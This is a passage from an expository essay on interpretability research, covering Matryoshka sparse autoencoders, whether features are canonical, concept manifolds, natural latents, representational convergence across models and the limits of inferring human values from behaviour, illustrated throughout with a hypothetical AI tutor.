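Here *ĥ*₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary and *ĥ*ₙ is the reconstruction from all the latents. The main experiment used five nested dictionaries, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. A limit on the average number of active latents replaced the sparsity penalty.

Suppose the tutor's "confused" latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the long-division latent only to a larger one. If the "confused" latent doesn't fire when a pupil is stuck on long division, the smallest dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it does fire, the smallest dictionary produces (1, 0), and the error falls to 1. The larger dictionary can then supply the missing (0, 1). Absorption therefore incurs a penalty that the ordinary loss doesn't impose.

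Matryoshka SAEs worked well against absorption, the problem they were built to address. With an average of 40 active latents per token in Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE without nesting. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, a general latent for female words stopped firing on the name "Lily" when the researchers enlarged an ordinary dictionary from 300 to 1,000 latents. In a Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents, the general latent still fired on "Lily", even though the name also had its own latent. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept while leaving others intact, and on most measures their performance held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

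The drawbacks were modest. Training took about 50% longer, and the reconstructions explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%. The new design had no clear advantage on models trained only to play board games, where researchers know what the features should be.

Nesting is less certain to help with a concept like honesty. The absorption figures come from spelling, where every token has a right answer. More importantly, the loss favours latents that help to rebuild many activations, so "general" here means something close to "frequent". Honesty is abstract but may not come up very often, in which case the loss would not move it into a small dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same valuable features recur across training runs or sparsity settings. Researchers also have to decide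 where each nested dictionary ends. In tests by Bussmann and colleagues, three nested dictionaries allowed more absorption than five, while ten reduced it slightly but made the latents score worse on an automated measure of interpretability.

### The dispute over canonical units

These difficulties would matter less if there were one correct list of features that SAEs merely found imperfectly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say such a list would have to be unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They tested SAEs for completeness and atomicity.

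To test completeness, researchers took latents from a larger SAE and inserted them into a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction because they carried information it lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated information it already had, and the researchers could swap these for their counterparts in the smaller SAE. When they compared an SAE of 1,536 latents with one of 768, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

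Larger dictionaries do worse on atomicity because they have more room for combined latents like the tutor's "sign error and confused pupil", which the sparsity penalty favours. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn those six features, while a large one can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square". To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had to describe each direction as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

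This is good evidence that many latents are compounds, but it doesn't show that the parts are the true units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so "Einstein" may be more than a scientist plus Germany plus fame. The meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse descriptions, and the same pressure toward sparsity produced the compounds. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

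### Concepts that lie along curves

Some concepts may not divide into separate directions at any level. Temperature, for example, varies continuously, and the days of the week form a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days lay roughly on a loop, and those for colours lay on a curved surface on which hue and lightness varied. They call these shapes manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to that of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affected its behaviour.

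They describe three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, the same few latents are active everywhere on the curve, and their strengths give the position, much as coordinates do. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve and is inactive elsewhere. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group of them accounts for the whole curve. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, the result went from shattering to compact capture to dilution as the researchers raised the number of active latents.

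On Llama they found dilution. On average across five types of SAE, including Matryoshka, rebuilding a manifold took far more latents than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the work from the company where much of the team is based, gives the example of temperature, with one latent for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other. Someone who read only one of these latents' labels would not learn that the model has a concept of temperature.

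If the tutor represents how well a pupil understands fractions as a position on a curve, there may be no single latent for "understands fractions". Its developers might instead find separate latents for "has just grasped the idea" and "can explain it to others". Strengthening one of these could push the activation off the curve, into a region where activations never occur in normal use. Bhalla and colleagues give this as the reason steering with single latents often fails. Their account also partly explains why dictionaries trained with different seeds differ, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve.

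A researcher can try to put the stretches back together. Latents on the same manifold should tend either to fire together or to exclude one another, and Bhalla and colleagues look for both patterns with a model borrowed from physics. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 when latent *i* is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

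where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number *a*ᵢ accounts for how often a latent fires overall. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the others. Grouping latents with strong values of *J*, in either direction, recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also turned up one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not work. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

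### Two levels in the same activation

A network can use two levels of abstraction at once, so researchers cannot always choose the level for convenience. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has constructed an example in which a network does this and no dictionary can capture both levels.

The network in his example has features for a thousand animals, only a few of which are present at a time. It stores all these features in a fifty-dimensional part of activation space. The fifty dimensions have their own meanings, such as size, furriness and tail length, so each animal's direction is a particular combination of attributes. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while others read the attribute directions. One of the latter might infer that a furry animal in the room is a problem for people with allergies. Circuits that deal with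 houses or economies might also use the size direction.

An example with two attributes shows the difficulty. Suppose size is (1, 0), furriness is (0, 1) and "bear" is (0.6, 0.8). When a bear is present at strength 1, the activation is (0.6, 0.8), which equals either 1 × bear or 0.6 × size + 0.8 × furriness. Each description is complete, so adding them together gives (1.2, 1.6), twice the activation. Halving every coefficient to get 0.5 × bear + 0.3 × size + 0.4 × furriness restores the total to (0.6, 0.8), but the coefficients are then wrong, because a circuit that projects the activation onto the bear direction gets 1 rather than the dictionary's 0.5.

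A researcher who describes the activations using only animal features, at full strength, gets a clear picture of the circuits that store facts about elephants, but a circuit that reads size has small connections to a thousand animals. Using only attributes makes the size circuit clear, but a circuit that reads "elephant" then has fifty connections. If the researcher uses both sets at half strength, every circuit looks messy, because half of what it reads appears to come from the other level.

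An SAE would probably learn features for the animals rather than for their attributes. If an animal's fifty attribute coefficients are all about the same size, each is around 1/√50, or 0.14, and they sum to about 7. A single animal feature needs only one coefficient of 1, so the sparsity penalty is much smaller. The resulting dictionary would be tidy, but it would leave out the attributes, which are the level at which the allergy circuit works.

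Critics replied that such a network has no real concept of an elephant. If an elephant is only a bundle of attributes, then an elephant and a rabbit with all the same attributes are identical to the network, and the attributes are the true units. Bushnaq accepts that the network can't represent an elephant without also representing its attributes, but he only partly accepts the point about the rabbit. The network can't give a rabbit arbitrary attribute values, but it can add a few attribute directions to the rabbit direction, and the circuits that store facts about rabbits will still respond. In his view, certain bundles are special because circuits read exactly those bundles, and an account purely in terms of attributes would hide this. He tentatively expects the same problem in a variant he suggested with a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty that give each animal its own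 identity. The example proves that a network can work this way. It is unknown how many real networks do, although Bushnaq suspects that it is common. He proposes starting with the circuits, by breaking the network's weights into simple mechanisms and then seeing which directions each mechanism reads.

### From small parts to larger structures

Researchers who study features and circuits don't necessarily expect to describe a whole network at that level. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) compares features and circuits to the axioms of mathematics and to a computer's basic instructions. Mathematicians seldom work from axioms, and programmers seldom write basic instructions, but both can go back to them to check higher-level claims. He hopes interpretability can acquire a similar foundation and then build larger concepts on it.

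He starts at the bottom because a search from the top is easily misled. Image classifiers reliably develop a detector for dogs' heads. In the layer before it, the network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe can combine these to recognise dogs' heads very accurately. A researcher who trained the probe would conclude that the layer has a dog-head feature when it only has the features that make one up. A probe for "understands fractions" could mislead the tutor's developers in the same way.

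Olah also gives some evidence that larger structures exist. Features often come in families whose members differ in one variable, such as the orientation of an edge, or "token X in language Y" in language models. When an architecture has separate branches, related features often group together in the same branch, a little like regions of a brain. Most of his examples come from vision models because superposition makes such patterns hard to see in language models. He describes the whole idea as very speculative.

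The manifolds in Llama partly support his view. A set of latents for temperatures or years closely resembles one of his families, and Bhalla and colleagues found several such sets by starting from individual latents. Their findings also count against the analogy with axioms, because the latents in a dictionary change with its size, its sparsity and the random seed, while axioms stay the same whatever mathematicians build on them. In Bushnaq's example, a researcher can have a complete and accurate list of animal features and still find the attribute circuits nearly unreadable.

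Identifying the parts of an AI system, even correctly, may not be enough to explain the whole. Bushnaq thinks researchers have to understand the small mechanisms first, but he points out that a person can understand every function in a program and still be unable to predict what it will do after running for a year. An AI system's goals may similarly become apparent only over many steps of computation, so an analysis of one step could miss them. Goodfire makes a related point that researchers who discover manifolds still need to learn what operations the network performs on them.

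Olah mentions that biologists studied inherited traits before anyone knew that DNA carried them. The low-level account later explained the high-level one and accounted for its exceptions. A similar order seems more realistic for interpretability. People will probably have to start with concepts such as honesty or understanding, and can then use features to help check whether the network has anything that corresponds to them. This is a smaller role for features than building the high-level account from the parts, but it is useful because the dog-head example suggests that high-level claims need checking.

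### Choosing a level in practice

The right level depends on what a researcher wants to do. Someone tracing how a model spells words may want separate latents for capital and lower-case letters. Someone trying to detect deception needs a feature that responds to every kind of deception, and should worry most about missed cases. Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes on the task itself. A Matryoshka SAE reduces the training needed for this, because one run supplies several nested dictionaries.

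The methods that Chanin and colleagues used to measure splitting and absorption can also test whether developers have chosen the wrong level of abstraction. Suppose the tutor's developers have a latent they think means "pupil is confused". They would first collect and label conversations that show many kinds of confusion (about long division, the wording of a question, or what the tutor just said) and some that show only something similar, such as boredom. They would then train an ordinary probe on the same activations and compare it with the latent.

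The developers would look for splitting by building a classifier from the single best latent, then from the best two, then the best three. Chanin and colleagues score such classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. They count a concept as split if adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent clearly raised the score for the letter L but made little difference for N. If the tutor's score jumped like that, the developers would need to treat the latents as a group.

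To look for absorption, they would collect the cases that the probe detects and the latent misses. If most of these are about long division, they would check which latent fires on them, and whether setting it to zero stops the tutor from responding to the pupil's confusion. They could then remove the part of that latent's direction that lies along the probe and repeat the test. If zeroing the latent no longer has an effect, it had probably absorbed the general concept. This causal test also guards against Olah's dog-head problem, because a probe can succeed by combining features that the tutor never combines at that layer.

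A level that is too general produces false alarms. If the latent also fires for bored pupils, it may mean "the lesson is going badly", and the developers would look for something narrower. If the missed cases follow a gradual scale, for example if the latent fires for mild confusion but stops firing as the confusion deepens, it may capture only one stretch of a curve. The developers would then try grouping latents that tend to fire together.

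These tests can miss failures. Chanin and colleagues count absorption only when one latent clearly dominates and the general latent does not activate at all, so their measure probably understates the problem. It also stopped working beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model had copied information about the first letter to a later token, and changing the original token had little effect. Every test also depends on examples that people have chosen and labelled. If the developers don't think to include pupils who hide their confusion by agreeing with everything, they won't discover that the latent misses them.

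## Testing whether a network's concepts match human concepts

Developers cannot label every kind of conversation. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it would give them a general reason to expect a network's concepts to match human ones in the unlabelled cases too.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis makes three claims: the world supports good summaries, different learners find the same summaries, and people use those summaries too. Teachers find the concept "understands fractions" useful, which is some evidence that a pupil's knowledge can be summarized. If each of her answers depended on a separate quirk, no summary of her knowledge would predict the next answer, and the concept would be useless to both a teacher and a tutor.

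The claim about learners requires good summaries to be fairly few and far apart, not just to exist. Suppose one tutor tracks a pupil's understanding and confidence separately, while another tracks a single score that is two parts understanding and one part confidence. If every other mixture predicted nearly as well, two tutors would have no reason to settle on the same one. Learners don't all need to have the same summaries at the same time, though. Nobody had the concept of a computer virus in 1950, but people learned it from a few examples once such viruses existed.

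Networks could also share concepts that people lack. Because language models learn from human writing, they would acquire human concepts even when those are pure convention, like the weekend or the offside rule. Developers can still use a match with these concepts, but it gives less assurance about unlabelled cases, because the network may have learned only the uses of the concept that appear in its training data.

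### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace the vague idea of a good summary with two conditions. A quantity that meets both is a natural latent. (The word "latent" here means an unobserved quantity in a learner's model of the world, which is different from an entry in an SAE's dictionary.) Take two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a candidate quantity Λ. The first condition is mediation, which holds if the parts are independent once Λ is known:

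*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which holds if either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

*H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≈ 0 and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≈ 0

*H* is entropy, the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. A thermometer in either of two distant corners gives the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one corner by studying those in the other.

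Earlier work in the programme used a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that a learner can recover the latent about equally well after dropping any one part. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives the example of a biased die, where a learner can estimate the bias about as well from 999 rolls as from 1,000. A single roll gives very little information about the bias, so the die fails the stricter condition if each roll counts as a part. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by grouping the rolls into two large batches, which also gives tighter error bounds.

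In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Before the flips, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition only approximately, because one batch gives the bias to within about 0.03 and no finite number of flips would give it exactly.

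Wentworth and Lorell therefore also consider a cruder quantity, the median of a batch, which is essentially whether most of its flips came up heads. If the first batch has 700 heads, the second will almost certainly have a majority of heads too. The second median is in doubt only when the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. A rough estimate gives about 0.06 bits, because biases within 0.03 of one half make up about 6% of the range, and for those the median is close to a fair toss, which has one bit of uncertainty.

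However, the median is a poor mediator. Someone who knows only that most flips are heads should expect about 750 heads in the second batch. If they then learn that the first batch had 900, they should expect about 900 in the second, so the batches still share information that the median leaves out. Here the bias is the mediator and the median is the redundant quantity, and neither is a perfect natural latent.

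### What the theorems guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that a quantity that mediates between the parts determines any quantity that is redundant across them. Once the mediator is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. The redundant quantity can be computed from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, so it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. When the conditions hold approximately, the remaining uncertainty about the redundant quantity is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For the coin, this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so the bias very nearly determines the median. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a different proof of the theorem.

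The second theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each has a latent that mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if Alice's latent is natural. The "if" direction follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" direction, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from *X*₁ alone, and by the same argument from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

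Suppose a human teacher and an AI tutor both predict a pupil's written work and her explanation at the board the next day. If the teacher's concept "understands fractions" is a natural latent over the work and the explanation, then any tutor that makes the same predictions as the teacher and represents whatever connects the two contains enough information to recover the teacher's concept. This result holds for any architecture and any training method.

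Its assumptions are also strong, and natural latents do not always exist. If the pupil copied her homework, the written work shows little about her understanding, so redundancy fails. If she struggles with English, her written work and her explanation will both suffer for a reason other than her understanding of fractions, so mediation fails.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, because the division affects how much redundant information the parts share. If two dogs share a short lead, the position of each roughly reveals the position of the other. But if the dogs are described by their midpoint and the gap between them, neither number need reveal anything about the other. The usual reply is that learners will tend to divide the world in the same way, because physical influences travel through neighbouring places and senses take in the world in local pieces.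 This is plausible for dogs but less clear for a conversation, where one learner might take sentences as the parts and another might take topics.

The most serious gap is that the tutor's internal state could determine whether the pupil understands even if there is no practical way to read this from that state. The product of two large primes, for example, determines the primes, but nobody knows a fast way to compute them from it on an ordinary computer. The theorem also does not imply that the tutor uses the concept. A tutor that memorised all the pupil's written work would satisfy the theorem, because that work determines her level of understanding, but the tutor might have no feature for understanding.

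Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect networks to represent natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that mediates between the parts, so a system that can pass along only limited information has an incentive to represent it. It is also the largest quantity that is redundant across the parts, which makes it useful to a system that must cope with faulty inputs. Real networks face both constraints, so the reasoning probably applies to them to some extent, but it is an argument about incentives that the theorems do not cover.

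### Natural latents as a guide to extraction

An SAE's loss doesn't measure whether its features match anything in the world, and the features it learns change with dictionary size and random seed. The natural latent conditions would give researchers a criterion that depends on the data instead. They could split each conversation in two, read a candidate feature from each half separately, and check that the readings agree. Then, among conversations with the same reading, they could check whether the first half still helps predict the second. A feature for one phrase would usually fail the first check, because the phrase appears in only one half. A feature for "understands fractions" ought to pass both, at least roughly. But a feature for "this conversation is in French" ought to pass too, so the checks narrow the search without identifying the concept developers want.

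*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how to construct a candidate natural latent by redrawing parts of the data given the rest. The candidate is within known bounds of the best natural latent available, so if it is poor, no other is much better. This would improve on SAEs, where failing to find a feature is only weak evidence that it is absent. However, researchers would first need the joint probabilities of all the parts, and for real conversations they would have to estimate these, probably with another network.

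Researchers could test the hypothesis by extracting features from several networks with different designs and training data, then checking which features recur and whether the recurring ones cover the same cases as human concepts. Most of the large experiments so far have used a simpler method, comparing whole activation spaces without separating them into features.

### Evidence that representations converge

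In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They tested it with images paired with descriptions. For each image, a researcher lists the ten other images whose activations in a vision model are closest to its own. For its description, the researcher lists the ten closest descriptions in a language model. If the two lists have three pairs in common, the original pair scores 0.3. The average score over all pairs is called mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, with *k* = 10 here.

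Other measures compare the whole arrangement of samples. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, tabulates the similarity between every pair of samples in each network, then compares the two tables.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger networks can score higher by chance on measures of representational similarity, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). In wide networks, the activations can have many more dimensions than there are samples, which makes even unrelated networks look similar on CKA. Deeper networks also have more chances of a lucky match, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score.

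Their correction is to shuffle the descriptions so that they no longer belong to the images, repeat the whole procedure (including the search for the best layers) many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. With a threshold of 0.05 it becomes 0.37.

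Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 1,024 image and text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. It lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The expected chance agreement on neighbours is only 10 ÷ 1,023, about 1%, and does not depend on the network's width. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which samples are close to one another but do not agree on the distances. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

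A correlation of 0.85 shows that agreement rises steadily with capability, but the agreement itself could still be low. The language models were also open models several years old, and one of the vision families, CLIP, had learned from captioned images, so some of its agreement with language models is unsurprising. The correction may also have weakened the original case less than it seems to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA.

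You, Jang and colleagues (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026) think that Gröger and colleagues focused on the wrong difference between the two measures. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. They added a measure that is global but ignores distances. It starts with every sample separate and goes through the possible links from shortest to longest, keeping a link only if it joins two groups that are still unconnected. The result is a tree that connects all the samples, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. After the same correction, this score still rose with capability.

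They then made both measures stricter by giving each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| ÷ *t*)

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are the rescaled distances, and a smaller *t* requires closer agreement. For distances of 0.50 and 0.60, the weight is 0.83 when *t* is 1 and practically zero when *t* is 0.01. As *t* fell, agreement weakened and varied less with capability, both locally and globally. This suggests that networks converge on which things are related, but much less on how far apart they are. The strictest setting, with *t* at 0.0001, requires such close agreement that failing it is little evidence against convergence. The tree is also partly a local measure, because at least half of its links join a sample to its nearest neighbour. Some of the agreement on trees must therefore come from agreement on neighbours.

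Shared neighbours would help the tutor recognise understanding. If pupils who understand fractions sit close together in both a teacher's scheme and the tutor's, a few labelled examples may be enough to find the concept. Distances matter more when a system pursues the concept as a goal, because searching for the reply with the highest "understanding" score will lead it to replies far from the examples. Networks that group the same examples together may still differ in which replies they treat as extreme.

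All these scores also depend on the samples. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* observes that agreement can hardly be expected on inputs far from the models' training data. Ordinary pictures with descriptions are close to that data, but the tutor's developers are worried about unusual conversations.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. Suppose a state in the tutor occurs both when a pupil understands and when a pupil has memorised the answer. The state might represent understanding and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "understands or has memorised". Two networks could agree perfectly about neighbours while both representing "understands or has memorised". The paper suggests looking at what a system uses the representation for. For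 the tutor, this would mean checking whether it treats the two kinds of pupil differently when it chooses the next exercise.

None of these comparisons includes a person. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a way to include people. If scale and capability push models towards representing reality in the same way, and human brains represent it that way too, then larger and more capable models should match recorded brain activity more closely. This prediction is a suitable test of whether humans share the models' representation, but it concerns only overall similarity. A model could resemble a brain in general and still differ from it on the one concept that developers need.

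### Matching individual features

To compare single concepts, researchers have to match features across models. They can run two networks on the same text, record when each SAE latent fires, and pair the latents whose activity is most strongly correlated. They cannot compare the features' directions, because the axes of one network's activation space have no fixed relation to the axes of another's. Bricken and colleagues found that their hand-picked Arabic and DNA latents had close counterparts in a second network.

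An unmatched latent is harder to interpret because the second network may lack the concept, or its SAE may have missed it or split it across several latents. Since SAEs trained on the same network with different random seeds learn different latents, researchers should first measure how well those SAEs match each other and treat that as the ceiling. A 40% match between two networks would suggest that they differ very little if the ceiling were slightly above 40%, but a lot if it were 90%.

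Wentworth and Lorell cite less direct evidence, the success of model merging, in which engineers combine the parameters of several models into one working model. Merging would fail if the models stored unrelated concepts. But engineers usually merge models fine-tuned from a common ancestor, which shared their concepts from the start.

### Too many abstractions, and different senses

Steiner's *Take 4* raises the concern that a network will have too many human concepts, whereas people usually worry that it will have too few. People talk about one another in several vocabularies, which contain more than one concept called "human values". A doctor, a parent and an economist would each mean something different by "good for the pupil", and each meaning is useful for predicting something. Steiner argues that if one of these concepts is natural, nearly all of them probably are, and they may even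 shade into one another. A developer who finds a feature that fits "good for the pupil" may therefore have found a similar concept instead of the intended one. Steiner thinks the structure of the world would still go most of the way towards identifying the intended concept, but developers would need careful examples and high standards for judging results to go the rest of the way.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. More learning algorithms favour the more natural ones, and good models of the world represent them more simply, so AI systems should mostly use the most natural member of each cluster. The essay's guess is that the most natural abstraction of values is a minimal summary of the values people would be happy for a powerful system to optimise. A commenter objected that this concedes the point, because the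 system would learn something other than the values themselves. The answer was that the minimal summary captures what different models of human values have in common and that a system could safely optimise for it.

Nothing in the exchange supports the claim about safety, and the essay is explicitly tentative. The ranking is by ease of learning, which is a poor guide to what developers want. The most predictive concept near "good for the pupil" might well be "what the pupil and her parents will approve of". A reader's response to Steiner's post is more persuasive because it makes a more modest claim, that natural abstractions may be good enough to specify a limited technical task that has no strange side effects and ends with the system shutting down safely, even if they cannot specify everything people value.

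*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis on the grounds that a system's concepts depend on its senses. A system that cannot detect colour will not form the concept "blue", and the paper's author suspects that for almost any concept, one could build a system with different senses that observes the same world and never forms it. Wentworth and Lorell's second theorem already allows for this, since it applies only to learners that agree about the same observations. The objection is also weaker for concepts that show up in many parts of the world, because a learner can reach them through several senses and may still form them without one. It still applies to the tutor, which reads what pupils type and never sees their faces. If teachers judge confusion mainly by facial expression, a text-only tutor will have a somewhat different concept of it, however capable it becomes.

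### Systems more capable than people

A system that predicts the world better than people do will probably use some concepts that people lack. Suppose two households draw water from the same contaminated well, and both fall ill. The well's contamination accounts for the correlation between their illnesses. A nineteenth-century doctor who blamed bad air had no concept of such contamination and could not have derived it from the concepts he had. A modern doctor can easily work out which districts the earlier doctor would have called unhealthy.

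The theorems have the same asymmetry. Under them, a less capable learner's natural latent can be recovered from a more capable learner's model if the two agree about the observations in question. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about science, noting that general relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. The more capable learner's concepts can be recovered from the less capable learner's model only if that model already accounts for all the connections between the parts, and this condition fails wherever people have missed one.

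Developers of a very capable AI tutor might therefore still find the human concept "understands fractions" in it. But the tutor might choose its lessons using a different concept that predicts later success better and that teachers have no word for. People could perhaps learn such a concept from examples, as they learned about germs. Some concepts could be too large to learn this way, if they depend on thousands of quantities at once and no shorter summary works nearly as well. The convergence experiments cannot show how common such concepts will be, because a trend among models weaker than people at most tasks could level off or reverse in stronger models.

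### Physical objects and values

The best examples for the hypothesis are physical properties. The temperature of a gas can be measured in any part of it, and the colour of a bicycle can be seen in almost every patch of a photograph of it. Many learners have to predict such properties, and they all have the same evidence to learn from. The convergence experiments also mostly test concepts of this kind, since they use pictures and descriptions of what the pictures show.

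A person's values are harder to infer from observations. Suppose *X*₁ is what a pupil does on Monday evening and *X*₂ is what she says about school on Tuesday. Neither is enough to work out her values, because she could have skipped her homework for several reasons. Knowing her values also doesn't make *X*₁ and *X*₂ independent, since a bad night's sleep could affect both. More observations would reduce the first problem, as more flips do for the coin. They would not obviously reduce the second, because moods, habits and pressure from friends connect a person's actions over months.

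Learners seem much more likely to converge on concepts of the things people value, such as health, friendship and understanding, than on how much people value each of them. A parent and a teacher who disagree about homework can share every concept in the dispute, such as sleep, effort, exam results and enjoyment, and still rank them differently. Similarly, a network could represent each of those concepts perfectly without containing any single ranking of them.

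## Locating human values among a network's concepts

Ambitious value learning requires a ranking of the things people value, as well as concepts of them. To maximise a utility function for a pupil, an AI has to know how much an hour of her sleep is worth compared with an hour of practice. The usual proposal is to infer this from people's behaviour. But behaviour alone is insufficient even in principle, which is a large part of the reason for looking at a network's features instead.

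### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah treats ambitious value learning as a way to define good behaviour and sets aside how to compute it. With infinite computing power and data, researchers could place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how she got there, and record what she does. This assumption removes several practical dangers, such as an AI acting on its estimate of the utility function before the estimate has settled, so any remaining difficulty lies in the idea itself.

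Christiano calls one such difficulty the easy goal inference problem. Even if researchers had a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, they would still have to work out what she wants, and he considers that problem wide open. An AI could use the table to imitate the pupil who skips her homework, but the table would not show which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Existing methods mostly assume that people make simple errors, such as choosing at random with a bias towards better options. Christiano thinks this assumption can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

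*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also by Christiano, describes a less demanding alternative. A narrow value learner picks up the goals a person is currently pursuing, such as fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors that she would recognise as errors, but it does not replace her short-term goals with very different ones that would better serve her long-term values. An ambitious learner could do so, and if humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. It would need answers about population ethics, unforeseen technologies and which creatures matter, and people are uncertain and inconsistent about all of these.

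Narrow value learning seems to waste the abilities of an AI that can plan much better than people. Christiano replies that people's current goals include some very useful ones, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and finding out what they want. An AI could use all its abilities to pursue these. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, and an outcome could then count as valuable to the extent that they would judge it so after long deliberation. If he is right, interpretability researchers would need a robust feature for something like "the user is in meaningful control", but not one for everything people value. He admits that the relationship between narrow value learning and the control of superintelligent systems is not well understood.

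### One behaviour, several sets of values

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), give the problem of mistakes a mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Her behaviour π is the result:

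*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only π and has to infer both *p* and *R*. For example, if a pupil does exercises in the morning and watches videos in the evening, at least four pairs of *p* and *R* fit that behavior. In each pair, any action not mentioned has a reward of 0.

| How she plans | What she values | What an AI pursuing those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | Exercises +1 in the morning, videos +1 in the evening | Leave both habits alone |
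| Picks the action with the lowest reward | Exercises −1 in the morning, videos −1 in the evening | Reverse both habits |
| Acts as she does whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Picks the highest reward when fresh and the easiest action when tired | Exercises +1 at both times | Help her to practise in the evening |

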